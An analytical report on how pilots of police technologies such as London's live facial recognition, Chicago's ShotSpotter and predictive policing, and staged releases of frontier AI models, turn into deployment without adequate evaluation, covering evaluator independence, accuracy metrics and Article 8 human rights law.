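# When a staged AI pilot becomes deployment without adequate evaluation

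## What separates a pilot from a deployment

A pilot, or trial, is a limited use of a system that is meant to show whether and how to use it more widely. Police forces have introduced face-scanning cameras this way, and technology companies have introduced driverless taxis. AI developers do something similar when they release a new model to a few customers before releasing it to everyone. The usual justification is that faults do less harm on a small scale. But a pilot outside the laboratory already affects real people. The camera scans whoever walks past, and an officer may stop someone because of a wrong match. What the police learn is supposed to justify exposing people to that risk. If they learn nothing, or had already decided whether and how to use the cameras more widely, they have simply used the system on those people.

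The British government tried early on to define "pilot". In *Trying It Out*, a review for the Cabinet Office, Roger Jowell (2003) reserved the word for a rigorous evaluation that comes before national roll-out, while the policy is "still open to adjustment". He wrote that if ministers have already fixed the policy, a pilot is redundant and they should not run one. One of his examples is a test in Bristol of an information pack for home sellers. The test covered 159 houses and flats, compared the sales with an earlier study of the housing market, and identified changes that the pack needed.

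Government Social Research's *Guidance on effective use of pilots across government* still refers officials to Jowell's report. But the Cabinet Office's *Testing and piloting services* (2021) says that "piloting" now means many different things across government, from proofs of concept to "test and learns".

### The vocabulary

Deployment is the use of a system for its real purpose, with real consequences for people, though statutes define the word more narrowly. In 2018, for example, Chicago's police deployed a gunshot detector called ShotSpotter under a three-year, $33 million contract, and sent officers to the places where its microphones detected a bang. Many pilots are also deployments by this definition, because their consequences are just as real. Pilots differ in that somebody still has a decision to make, and the evidence can change it.

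A de facto deployment has the scale, duration or consequences of ordinary use, but nobody has decided to deploy the system on the basis of evidence. *Police Technology Experiments* (Joh, 2025) describes a clear case. From 2012 to 2019, Chicago's police used a model to rank people with recent arrests by their risk of shooting someone or being shot, and officers visited some of those at the top of the list to warn them. A study of the 2013 pilot found no sign that it had reduced gun violence. The department went on to use four more versions of the model, which nobody evaluated, and in 2020 it described the programme as "experimental research".

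AI companies have their own terms for the stages of a release. In a hypothetical case, a developer builds a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Its engineers first use the model on the company's own code, which is called internal deployment. Forty banks and software firms then get access in a limited preview. Some months later, any customer can buy the model, which is called general availability. The whole sequence is a staged release. A stage gate is a condition, fixed in advance, that the developer must meet before the next stage may begin. For example, the preview might not be allowed to start until outside testers have tried for two weeks to make the model write a working attack and failed.

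Internal deployment is easy to overlook because the model has no outside users. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine it anyway, since a model can cause harm without reaching a customer.

### What a pilot can find out

Functional performance is how well a system does its narrow technical task, such as matching faces. Operational effectiveness is whether using the system achieves what the organisation adopted it for, such as reducing crime. A system can do its task very well and still fail to achieve that purpose.

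For ShotSpotter, the functional question is whether the sound it detected was a gunshot, and the operational question is whether gun violence falls. Chicago's Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that 9.1 per cent of the police responses produced evidence of a gun offence. That figure is damaging, but it answers neither question. A real shot may leave no evidence by the time a patrol car arrives, so a low figure doesn't prove that the microphones were wrong. Even a high figure wouldn't have shown that fewer people were being shot. Measuring what the microphones miss would require firing test shots at known places and times, and measuring the effect on violence would require comparing similar districts with and without the system.

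Those are different studies, so the purpose has to be decided first. Jowell similarly distinguishes impact pilots, which test whether a policy has the intended effect, from process pilots, which test how best to deliver it. He wanted departments to say beforehand which kind they were running. A process pilot that goes smoothly shows that a policy can be delivered, but it is little evidence that the policy is worth delivering.

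The measures and the pass mark also have to be set before the results arrive. Suppose a face-scanning camera sees 50,000 people, ten of whom the police are looking for. It picks out eight of the ten and raises fifty false alerts. A press officer can truthfully report that the system found 80 per cent of the wanted people who passed, and a critic that 86 per cent of its alerts were wrong. Either number could be the right test, depending on what the police wanted to know and how much harm a false alert does to the person it flags. But if the police choose between them after seeing the results, the trial cannot fail. Joh makes the same point about side benefits. An arrest for drug possession may be welcome, but it shows nothing about gun violence if the officers were answering a gunshot alert and found no gun.

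The plan should also set the pilot's duration. Many policies take time to work, and Jowell warns that a short trial can make a sound policy look like a failure. AI systems also keep changing, more than his housing and welfare pilots did. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and means of release it covers. On that reasoning, a good result for one version is weak grounds for deploying its successor.

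### How a pilot might turn into ordinary use

A pilot could become a deployment in several ways without anybody quite deciding on it. The simplest is growth in scale. Ten cameras become thirty and then a hundred, and each step looks like more of the same test. Growth proves little by itself, since rare errors show up only in large samples and a good plan may call for them, so it matters whether the pilot's plan included the expansion.

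Repeatedly extending a pilot is similar. An extension is reasonable when the pilot has produced too little data, but it is more suspicious when nobody says what they hope to learn from the extra months.

Staff also come to depend on a tool as they build habits around it. In ten of the stop reports that Chicago's Inspector General reviewed, officers cited an area's general history of ShotSpotter alerts as part of their reason for stopping someone or for how they handled the stop, even when they were not responding to a particular alert. Business customers can become dependent too. A firm that has built a product on a preview model will suffer if the developer withdraws it, which gives the developer a respectable reason to keep it available.

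Sunk costs, whether in money or reputation, may make a programme harder to stop. Jowell's interviewees told him that once ministers had announced a policy with enough fanfare, the momentum towards national roll-out was sometimes impossible to resist. Chicago extended its ShotSpotter contract in 2023, two years after the Inspector General's report, and let it lapse only in September 2024, having spent more than $53 million. It is hard to know from outside whether past spending drove that extension, since a mayor can have other reasons.

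Finally, an organisation can go on calling a system a pilot after it has become a deployment, and it has a motive to do so. According to participants at a seminar on British policy-making, reported in the Policy Innovation Research Unit's *Policy Pilots and Evaluation* (2013), professionals and other interested groups may object less to a proposal presented as a pilot.

All five are hypotheses that can be tested against the histories of police facial recognition, Olympic video surveillance, driverless cars and frontier AI models. Another possible explanation is that some pilots did not drift into deployment, because the decision to go ahead was made before the evaluation was finished. Philip Davies, who had worked on Jowell's review, told the seminar that ministers would often announce a pilot and its national roll-out at the same time. Another researcher recalled a department that had settled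 a policy before the evaluators of its pilot finished their report, although the order of events made it seem that the pilot had shaped the policy.

In any of these cases, expansion after a favourable report does not show that the report influenced the decision, and neither does cancellation after an unfavourable one. Britain piloted a wage supplement called Earnings Top-Up for several years but never extended it nationally, because a general election brought in a government that preferred other measures. Better evidence would be a stage gate written down beforehand and a record of what happened when the system failed to meet it.

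### Who judges the result

Evaluator independence is an evaluator's freedom to choose questions, see the evidence and publish findings without the approval of the body being evaluated. An evaluator can have some of these freedoms without the others.

Money is the obvious threat to an auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough because the auditor may still hope for the next contract. Other professions start to worry when one client supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. AI auditors may find it hard to stay under that limit because there are so few frontier AI companies to audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. The fund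 would make each evaluator less dependent on any one company, though the money would still come from the industry under evaluation.

Who sets the questions may matter more. Companies normally "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, who is quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The British government's AI Security Institute counts choosing which risks to examine as part of an evaluator's independence. The companies describe a more modest role for outsiders. In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessors confirm and supplement the developers' own work "where appropriate". An evaluator in that role can find errors in a company's results but is badly placed to challenge its choice of questions.

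How strongly a finding of no faults counts as evidence depends on the evaluator's access. With the least access, an evaluator sends prompts to the finished product and reads the replies. Deeper access can include the model's internal parameters, a version without its safeguards, incident reports, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. An evaluator with only the least access can still show that a fault exists but is poorly placed to rule out faults.

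The last part is publication. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of the work. Timing matters because even a frank report cannot serve as a stage gate if it appears a month after general availability.

Even a fully independent evaluator has limits. AISI considers the science too immature for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

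### What human rights law asks

When a public authority in Europe runs a pilot that intrudes on private life, it has to satisfy Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to the article, any such interference needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and a democratic society must have a real need for it. A legitimate aim is usually easy to show, since preventing crime and protecting public safety both count.

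The European Court of Human Rights requires the legal basis to be law that people can find and whose effects they can foresee. To be foreseeable in this sense, the rules must be clear enough for people to know when and how the authorities may use a power on them. (Negligence law uses "foreseeable" differently, to describe a harm that a reasonable person would have anticipated.) This requirement is hard for a pilot to meet, because its organisers often want to leave open where the system will operate and whom it will look for.

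An interference is necessary under Article 8 if it meets a pressing social need, is proportionate, and rests on relevant and sufficient reasons. Article 8 contains no exemption for tests, so the authority needs these reasons at the start of a pilot, before it has the evidence of benefit it hopes to collect. Weaker reasons may be enough if the interference is small, for example if the pilot uses volunteers or runs for a few days at one site. That argument becomes harder to make as the pilot grows, and evidence of functional performance alone does little to support it, because a camera that matches faces accurately may still not reduce crime.

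### Joh's argument about experiments on people

Joh argues that when police try out an unproven tool on a neighbourhood, they are experimenting on human subjects without the hypothesis, protocol or measure of success that a researcher would have to write down. American research ethics draws on the Belmont Report of 1979, under which researchers should respect people's choices, maximise benefit and minimise harm, and share the burdens of research fairly. Joh finds none of this in the police programmes she examines, whose burdens fell mostly on poor Black and Hispanic districts.

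Her Los Angeles example shows how badly such an experiment can be designed and run. Under a programme called LASER, which ran from 2011 to 2019, police scored people to identify likely "chronic offenders" and added one point for every recent police contact. An officer could raise a man's score by stopping him again, and one told a researcher that he planned to. The city's Inspector General could not determine whether the programme had worked, partly because its goal had changed.

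Joh would require a review before any live test, and the review would cover whether the test is justified at all. The test would then need a defined hypothesis and protocol, followed by an evaluation. A failed experiment would have to stop.

The evidence for Joh's argument is limited because her three main cases all drew critical reports from city inspectors, so they show what can happen but not how often. Her definition of an experiment depends on whether anyone knows that the tool works, so a department that buys an unproven system outright and never calls it a pilot is still experimenting and owes people the same care. This weakens the objection, which a police chief might raise, that the cases were ordinary policing with new equipment. Joh does concede that the police did nothing like random assignment. Consent is a harder problem, because medical researchers can usually ask each patient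 but nobody can ask everyone who lives within range of a microphone. Joh's framework relies on ethical review instead, but she doesn't say who would carry it out or whether the reviewers could refuse permission.

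## London's facial recognition trials, 2016 to 2026

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016. It described that and nine later uses as tests, then adopted the technology in January 2020. It has since introduced new versions, again calling them pilots.

### How the cameras work

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of passers-by in real time with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. It converts each face in the video into a set of measurements and scores how closely these match the measurements of every photograph on the watchlist. If a score passes a threshold the operators have set, the software sends an alert with the two pictures side by side. An officer in a van or control room then judges whether they show the same person. If the officer thinks they do, colleagues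 on the street stop the person and check who they are.

The software can raise a false alert for someone who is not on the watchlist, or miss someone who is. A higher threshold gives fewer false alerts but more misses. A longer watchlist gives more false alerts, because every extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to look like somebody on it. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) estimates that a later version of the Met's software raises a false alert for about one passer-by in 60,000 when the watchlist holds 1,000 photographs. With 10,000 photographs, the software compares each passer-by with ten times as many faces, and the rate rises to about one in 6,000.

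### Ten test deployments

The Met decided in 2016 to try facial recognition at fixed sites and evaluate it, according to Nelson (2018) in *Metropolitan Police Service Privacy Impact Assessment*. The Independent's *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm* reported in 2018 that the force had committed to at least ten trials before a full evaluation, so the number of deployments does not show that the pilot drifted into routine use. The Met had finished ten by February 2019, nine of them in London, using software from the Japanese company NEC. The figures below come from Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*.

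| Deployment | Date | Watchlist size | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival | August 2016 | 266 | 1 |
| Notting Hill Carnival | August 2017 | 528 | 96 |
| Remembrance Sunday, Whitehall | November 2017 | 42 | 7 |
| Port of Hull | June 2018 | 144 | 0 |
| Stratford | 28 June 2018 | 489 | 5 |
| Stratford | 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 |
| Soho | 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 |
| Soho | 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 |
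| Romford | 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 |
| Romford | 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 |

The trials were working police operations in which officers stopped passers-by whom the software matched to watchlists of real people, most of them wanted by the police or the courts. An official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office* lists ten correct identifications and eight arrests. The Met had spent £240,000 on software and equipment but did not record the cost of preparation and staff, so nobody could work out whether the same officers would have caught more people by ordinary means.

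Passers-by had not agreed to take part. The Met put up signs and handed out leaflets, but people who wanted to avoid the cameras had to notice in time and find another route. At some sites they could cross the road, while at another the detour took 18 minutes. Some officers treated people who walked away from the cameras as suspicious, though in medical research walking away counts as declining to take part. These officers arrested some of them for offences more minor than those the trial was supposed to target.

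The Met could have learned some of this with less intrusion. The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises on policing in the capital, pointed out in 2018 that the force could have measured the software's errors on people who had consented to a simulation. The Met ran a trial with a watchlist made up only of volunteers in April 2019, after it had finished the ten public deployments. Members of its evaluation team told Fussey and Murray that such an artificial setting offered limited lessons for real policing, which is a reasonable defence of a live trial but doesn't explain why the live trials came first.

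Two official watchdogs also doubted that the pilots were trials. Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner, told MPs in March 2019 that a trial should end in an evidence-based decision about whether to go ahead. He said police tended to see one as "something you try before you use it operationally". Tony Porter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, thought people had come to see the pilots as "de facto, a policing operation that grows and evolves".

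### What the design could not measure

A trial on real suspects can't show how many of them the software misses. If a man on the Soho watchlist walks past the camera and the software fails to recognise him, no alert sounds and nobody stops him. The police don't know which of the 2,226 people on the list came to Soho that day, so they can't work out what share of those visitors the software recognised.

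As a partial remedy, the Met kept a "blue list" of police officers, technical staff and others who were helping with the trial, alongside the real watchlist. Evaluators knew when a helper had walked past, so they could count how often the system missed one. For the older software, Mansfield gives an average recognition rate of about 72 per cent over four deployments, so it missed more than one helper in four. But helpers may be easier to recognise than people who don't want the police to find them, so the rate for real suspects could well have been lower.

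Deployments were also difficult to compare. Watchlists grew from a few hundred names to more than 2,000, and some planners argued that longer lists would produce more matches. But the 2017 carnival produced 96 alerts from a list of 528, while Soho produced five alerts one day and nine the next, using the same list on both days. Over the same period, the Met switched to a different version of the software, bought better cameras after Soho, and narrowed the grounds for putting someone on the list. The crowds and the hours of filming varied too, so nobody could say which change explained a better or worse result. More alerts would not necessarily have meant better performance, since longer lists also produce more false alerts.

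The Met could have kept the same watchlist and equipment for several deployments and varied only the site. It had some reason not to, because a police force that knows its cameras are poor will want to replace them. It also kept a log of lessons and acted on many of them. Making changes between deployments was a sensible way to improve the system, but it left little evidence for deciding whether to adopt it.

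### What Fussey and Murray saw

Pete Fussey, a sociologist, and Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, observed the last six deployments in full. They sat with officers in the control room, attended briefings and planning meetings, and read the force's legal documents. The Met refused none of their interview requests. The Met paid for the trials, while a public research council funded Fussey and Murray's research through a project at the University of Essex. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, described their report as commissioned by the Met, but Fussey and Murray state that their work was independent and externally funded.

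The researchers who evaluated the Met's trials were largely independent, but they began only in June 2018, after the fourth deployment, so they could not examine in detail how the Met had decided to hold trials. Before publishing their report, they sent the Met a draft and offered it a right of reply, which it declined. After publication, the Met attacked the findings in the press.

The Met said it wanted to know whether facial recognition was an effective policing tactic. Fussey and Murray's most important finding about the trials as a pilot is that there was a clear plan for testing how well the software matched faces, but none for finding out whether the matches helped the police. At Stratford, officers told them variously that the cameras would detect wanted people, deter crime, disrupt it or move it elsewhere. The officers also claimed that the cameras reassured the public. The force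 had compiled "community impact assessments" to support that claim, but these consisted of police statistics and intelligence, and nobody had asked local people about the cameras.

Fussey and Murray applied the three-part human rights test to the trials. No statute expressly authorised the cameras, so the Met relied on its general common-law powers and on legislation about surveillance cameras. They thought this legal basis was too vague for the public to foresee when the police would scan them or who might be put on a watchlist. The Met's document setting out its legal case was dated 23 July 2018, after five deployments had taken place. Fussey and Murray could not tell whether an earlier version existed.

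Fussey and Murray also found that the Met had not adequately shown the trials were necessary. It had not properly considered less intrusive alternatives, and it had no clear rule about how serious an offence must be to put someone on a watchlist. Because some records were out of date, the system flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for lesser matters that would probably not have justified listing them. Fussey and Murray concluded that a court might well find the trials unlawful. A year later, the Court of Appeal ruled against similar deployments by South Wales Police, but no court has ruled on the London trials.

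The Met told its officers that an alert was not proof of identity and that they must make up their own minds. This human check was supposed to filter out the software's mistakes, but Fussey and Murray saw what they call a "presumption to intervene". Officers in the control room sometimes radioed a description to the street while they were still deciding whether the pictures matched, and every time they did, their colleagues tried to stop the person. At the second Romford deployment, officers on the street saw the alerts on handheld devices. They often overruled the control room when it decided not to stop someone, but never when it decided to make a stop.

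A false alert could be frightening. Liberty, a human rights group, made public one case in which plain-clothes officers led a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform into a side street by his wrists. They then found that the software had misidentified him.

### Three figures for accuracy

The cameras raised 46 alerts in the six deployments that Fussey and Murray watched. Three came before the street teams were in place and one was a repeat for the same person, which leaves 42. Officers compared the pictures and rejected 16. They tried to stop the other 26 people, lost four in the crowd, and checked the identity of 22. The match was wrong for 14 of them and right for eight.

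| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that an identity check confirmed | 8 of 42 | 19% |
| Completed stops that found the right person | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| False alerts per face scanned (older software, four deployments) | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

Journalists took the lowest accuracy figure, 19 per cent, and reported it as an 81 per cent error rate. Thompson called the system "81 per cent inaccurate", and *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police* (Davies, 2019) reported that the same share of people it flagged were innocent. That figure counts every unconfirmed alert as a mistake, which Fussey and Murray warned against. Identity checks proved 14 of the 42 alerts wrong, but no identity checks were made for another 20. If all 20 were correct, the software was right 28 times out of 42, or 67 per cent of the time. If none were, it was right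 8 times, or 19 per cent. The true rate is probably nearer 19 per cent, because officers had looked at 16 of the 20 alerts and rejected them, although the same officers were wrong about most of the people they did stop.

The Cardiff University team that evaluated the South Wales trials counted an alert as false if an officer rejected it. By that definition, only 16 of the Met's 42 alerts (38 per cent) were false. But the definition would count the 14 alerts that led officers to stop the wrong person as successes, so it is a poor measure when officers are too ready to believe the software.

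Defenders of the technology usually divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which always gives a small result because thousands of people may pass a camera in an hour. Critics divide by the number of alerts instead. By that measure, The Independent reported in 2018 that 98 per cent of the Met's alerts were false. One in 1,000 is a fair estimate of the risk of a false alert for somebody walking through Romford, but an officer about to stop somebody after an alert should know that such stops found the wrong person nearly two times in three.

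### The police's own evaluations

The Met also commissioned an evaluation from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The evaluation, published in 2020, concluded that facial recognition would help the force stop dangerous people and make London safer. Supporting that claim about operational effectiveness would require evidence about crime, which the trials had no plan to collect.

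On 24 January 2020 the Met announced that it would begin operational use of the cameras. It said it would send them to specific places to tackle serious crime, such as gun and knife violence and child sexual exploitation (Sims, 2020, *Met begins operational use of Live Facial Recognition (LFR) technology*). *Met police deploy live facial recognition technology* (The Guardian, 2020) carried accusations that the force was defying its own watchdogs. Since the laboratory's report dates from the same year, outsiders had at most three weeks to read it before the decision. Fussey and Murray's report had been public for six months, but the Met went ahead without answering its main criticism, that the trials had not tested whether the cameras were useful to the police.

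The laboratory's next study was much better designed. In the summer of 2022, it sent people past the cameras during five ordinary police deployments in London and Cardiff. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that there were 401 of them, a mixture of actors, extras and police cadets. Each wore a barcoded badge and was asked to have it scanned for each of ten walks, so the laboratory knew who had passed and could count the misses. It kept the volunteers off the real watchlists and later replayed the saved video against a test list that included their photographs and about 178,000 others, so no officer had to stop anyone for the measurement.

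Mansfield, who wrote up the study, found that the newer software recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers, up from 72 per cent in the earlier trials, and raised far fewer false alerts. It did worse with people under 20, recognising 83 per cent of them, partly because shorter people were hidden behind others in a crowd. Differences by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant at the software's default threshold of 0.6. At lower thresholds, significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or White volunteers set off false alerts, so Mansfield advised the police to stay at 0.6 or above.

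The police could use this finding to decide how to set the equipment. But Sims's headline, *Facial recognition technology report finds no risk of bias or discrimination*, goes further than the evidence allows. Only seven volunteers set off false alerts at the default threshold, too few to rule out a moderate difference between groups. The study also did not cover the officers who judge the alerts or the choice of where to put the cameras. Sims reported that the police would resume using the cameras as a result of the study, so in this case, at least, an evaluation does seem to have affected what they did next.

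The laboratory has since reused the 2022 video to test software from another company, Corsight, without filming any new volunteers. The Met could have tested much of its original software's functional performance the same way, by filming volunteers in a crowd and running the matching on the footage later.

The police chose the questions for both studies. According to their own summary, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, they wanted to understand how the algorithms performed in real conditions and whether they treated people differently by race, age or sex. Those are good questions, but neither is about crime. In October 2023, almost four years after adopting the cameras, the Met and the Alan Turing Institute hosted a workshop on how to evaluate them. *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald, 2023) records that the participants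 discussed the aims, methods and challenges of evaluation.

### Volunteers in Berlin and Nice

Police in Germany and France had already tried a different approach. From August 2017 to July 2018, the German Federal Police and the national railway tested software from three suppliers at Südkreuz station in Berlin. They recruited 312 volunteers for the first phase, put only the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist, and gave each volunteer a transmitter that recorded when they came near the cameras. If a volunteer passed without triggering an alert, the evaluators knew the software had missed them. The station was busy enough for the results to give some indication of how the software would perform at other stations.

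The test's organisers marked separate routes for passengers who did not want to take part, but critics said the cameras still scanned people who had not knowingly agreed. Volunteers learned only later that their transmitters also recorded speed and temperature. The interior ministry had not said beforehand what result would count as success. It then announced 80 per cent accuracy, although success rates in the test ranged from 12 to 65.8 per cent.

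Even so, in January 2020, the month the Met went operational, Germany's interior ministry decided to put more ordinary cameras in stations and leave out facial recognition for the time being. The evaluators had seen value in the technology but wanted to settle who would be responsible for it and which databases it would use. It's hard to know how much the test results influenced the ministry, since there was also political opposition. But because the test used volunteers, the police had not come to depend on the system for arrests, which left the ministry free to wait.

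The trial in Nice shows that using volunteers is not enough to make a test adequate. The city tested facial recognition for three days at its carnival in February 2019, using software the supplier provided for free. Only eight volunteers supplied photographs for one of the main tests. Even if the software had recognised all eight, this would have been weak evidence, because a system that misses three people in ten would still do so about once in 17 attempts. The city called the trial a success and announced plans for longer ones.

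### The dispute about evidence

In 2025, the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li compared the trials in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice. They concluded that none had clearly shown that facial recognition made the police better at finding and arresting suspects, or how much better. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* reports their warning that such tests may become "show trials", public performances that make a controversial technology look legitimate. Yeung and Li wanted the police to say in advance what a test is for and what would count as success, and to show real benefits before using such an intrusive technology.

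Yeung and Li are right that the trials showed no clear benefit. London's eight arrests don't prove that the cameras helped, because nobody knows how many of those people the police would soon have found anyway. But Yeung and Li go too far in saying that the National Physical Laboratory did not report missed matches. The 89 per cent recognition rate that Mansfield reported means that the software missed 11 per cent of the volunteers, though the share of real suspects it misses is unknown.

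The Met told Computer Weekly that it had commissioned the laboratory because its early testing "was limited". It said the cameras had scanned more than 2.5 million faces so far in 2025 and raised 12 false alerts, or about one for every 208,000 faces. It also counted more than 1,300 arrests since the start of 2024. About 800 of those were in 2024, leaving about 500 in 2025 to compare with the 12 false alerts. On these figures, false alerts now appear far rarer than they were in Romford, both per face scanned and as a share of all alerts.

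The figure of 12 is surprisingly low, since Mansfield's rate for a watchlist of 10,000 would produce more than 400 false alerts from 2.5 million faces. The Met may use a higher threshold, which would also make the system miss more people, or it may define a false alert more narrowly. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025) objected that 80 per cent of the people whom the Met had wrongly flagged were Black. If there were still only a dozen or so false alerts, that would be about ten people, too few to show by itself that the software was biased. The high proportion could also reflect where the Met sends its cameras or whom it puts on its watchlists.

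Asress Gikay, another legal scholar, argues by contrast that a ban on live facial recognition would prevent the police from gathering the evidence that the technology's critics demand. He reasons that nobody can find out whether it reduces crime without using it in real policing.

He has a point that tests on volunteers can't measure operational effectiveness. But if the police were banned from stopping real suspects, they could still test functional performance with consenting volunteers and recorded video. His argument also assumes that the police will gather the evidence if the law lets them. In London they have been free to use the cameras on real suspects since 2016, and they had no plan for measuring the effect on policing in the ten trials. A narrower rule would answer both him and the critics by allowing a live trial only if the police had first shown how they would measure a benefit,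 and requiring them to stop if they found none.

### Croydon and the West End

In October 2025 the Met began a pilot that could have measured an effect on crime. It fixed 15 cameras to lamp posts and other street furniture in the centre of Croydon, in south London. *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*, a news item from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, places them at the two ends of a pedestrianised shopping street. Earlier cameras had needed a police van with officers inside, but officers could monitor these remotely. The Met switched them on only when it had officers in the area.

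By January 2026 the Met had counted 103 arrests in 13 deployments and claimed a 12 per cent fall in local crime, according to Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*. That is about eight arrests per deployment, compared with a total of eight across the ten original tests. The system had plainly become better at finding wanted people. When the pilot finished in March, the total was 170 arrests. The Met now put the fall in crime at 10.5 per cent compared with the same months a year earlier, and at 21 per cent for offences of violence against women and girls, according to IET.

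A comparison with the previous year can't separate the cameras' effect from that of everything else that changed. The Met would need a control area, a similar town centre without the cameras, and IET mentions none. If crime had fallen by 8 per cent in places like Croydon over the same winter, the cameras could account for only 2.5 points of the 10.5 per cent fall. The Met had also chosen Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen when crime is unusually high often improve anyway. Some crime may have moved to nearby streets, and the officers who came with the cameras might have had the same effect without them.

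The claim that the cameras reduced crime is harder to believe given how few hours they ran. In January the Met said that it had made an arrest every 34 minutes while the cameras were on. At that rate, 103 arrests would take about 58 hours, spread over roughly three months. That could still have reduced crime if the police caught some very active offenders, or if people stayed away because they didn't know when the cameras were running, but either explanation would need evidence. Since the Met chose when to run the cameras, it could have picked some of the days at random and compared them with similar days when it sent the same officers without cameras. This would have separated the effect of the cameras from that of the officers, though it would not have captured every lasting effect.

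The Met was also ambiguous about the status of its Croydon cameras. It called Croydon a pilot and promised an evaluation in the coming months, and it said in January that it had no plans to put permanent cameras elsewhere. Local councillors had complained as early as April 2025 that it was installing permanent cameras without consulting residents. On 24 June 2026, three months after the pilot ended, Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported that the force would bring live facial recognition to the West End and Soho. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quoted Sir Mark Rowley, the commissioner, as saying that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals". He may be right, but he could have made this general argument for technology before the Croydon pilot.

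The arrests probably helped persuade the Met. There is no sign that it had decided in advance what result would make it stop. In late January 2026 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced British police's largest ever expansion of facial recognition. The Croydon pilot still had two months to run, and the Home Office was still holding a public consultation on what the law should be.

*The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) sets out the case against the technology. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, wants the Met to stop using the cameras at once and publish their full cost. She has pointed out that the force scanned nearly two million faces in 2024 and made 804 arrests, which is about 2,500 faces for each arrest. Almost nobody who walks past is wanted, so the low arrest rate does not mean that the cameras work badly,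 but a test of necessity has to weigh the number of people scanned against whatever the arrests achieved.

### Trains and handheld devices

British Transport Police started their own six-month trial at London Bridge station on 11 February 2026, the day before the Home Office consultation closed. Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* quotes the officer in charge as promising a full assessment to review the outcomes, learn lessons and "inform future planning". The force could learn from this how to run the cameras in a crowded station, which makes the trial mainly a process pilot in Jowell's sense. The force would need to compare London Bridge with similar stations without the cameras to find out whether they make the railways safer.

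The Met has planned a six-month pilot of about 100 handheld devices, costing around £763,000. An officer photographs someone's face with a phone app, which searches for it among the Met's custody photographs. The force hopes this will spare people a trip to the police station when officers can't confirm a person's identity. Computer Weekly's *Met Police to ‘trial’ handheld facial recognition tech* reports that the plan became public only because Garbett questioned the mayor, Sadiq Khan, about it. The Met was still stating on its website that it did not use the technology.

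Mansfield found that this kind of search put the right record first every time, but he tested only people whose photographs were in the database. The search used no threshold, so it would also return a list of lookalikes for someone the police had never arrested. A useful pilot would count how often officers mistook a lookalike for the person they had photographed, how many people avoided a trip to the station, and how many people officers photographed without a good reason.

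Khan said that his policing office and the London Policing Ethics Panel would oversee the pilot, and that because it was only a pilot "it may not be rolled out". In Computer Weekly's account, he did not say what result would lead the Met to abandon it.

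## The British court rulings on facial recognition

Judges examined the trials in South Wales, where the police deployed live facial recognition 69 times between 2017 and 2020, but no court ruled on the trials in London.

### The South Wales trials

South Wales Police led the testing of facial recognition for forces across the country, with Home Office funding, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The force used NEC's software, as the Met did, at football matches, concerts and royal visits, and on shopping streets. A typical watchlist held 400 to 800 people. Most were suspects, missing people or people wanted on warrants, but the force also listed some who were only of possible interest for intelligence purposes. The first 50 or so deployments may have scanned about 500,000 faces.

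The Cardiff University team evaluated the trials in 2018. Preventing crime was one of the force's stated aims, but the researchers could not quantify any effect. They learned more about how well the software worked. The police had filled some of their watchlists with poor photographs from social media, which made the software less accurate, so the team ran a separate controlled test of image quality and the police changed their lists. The researchers also thought that the size and make-up of a watchlist affected the results, but they couldn't say how or why. The force had not set out what the trials were for beyond a general wish to see how useful the system was, so it is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure.

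### Edward Bridges's claim

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the trials in October 2018 with the support of Liberty. He said that the cameras had filmed him twice. The first time was on 21 December 2017, when he was near a police van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area. The watchlists that day included every person suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software raised ten alerts, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests. The second was on 27 March 2018, when he was protesting outside a defence exhibition. The software correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's event, and the police took no action against her.

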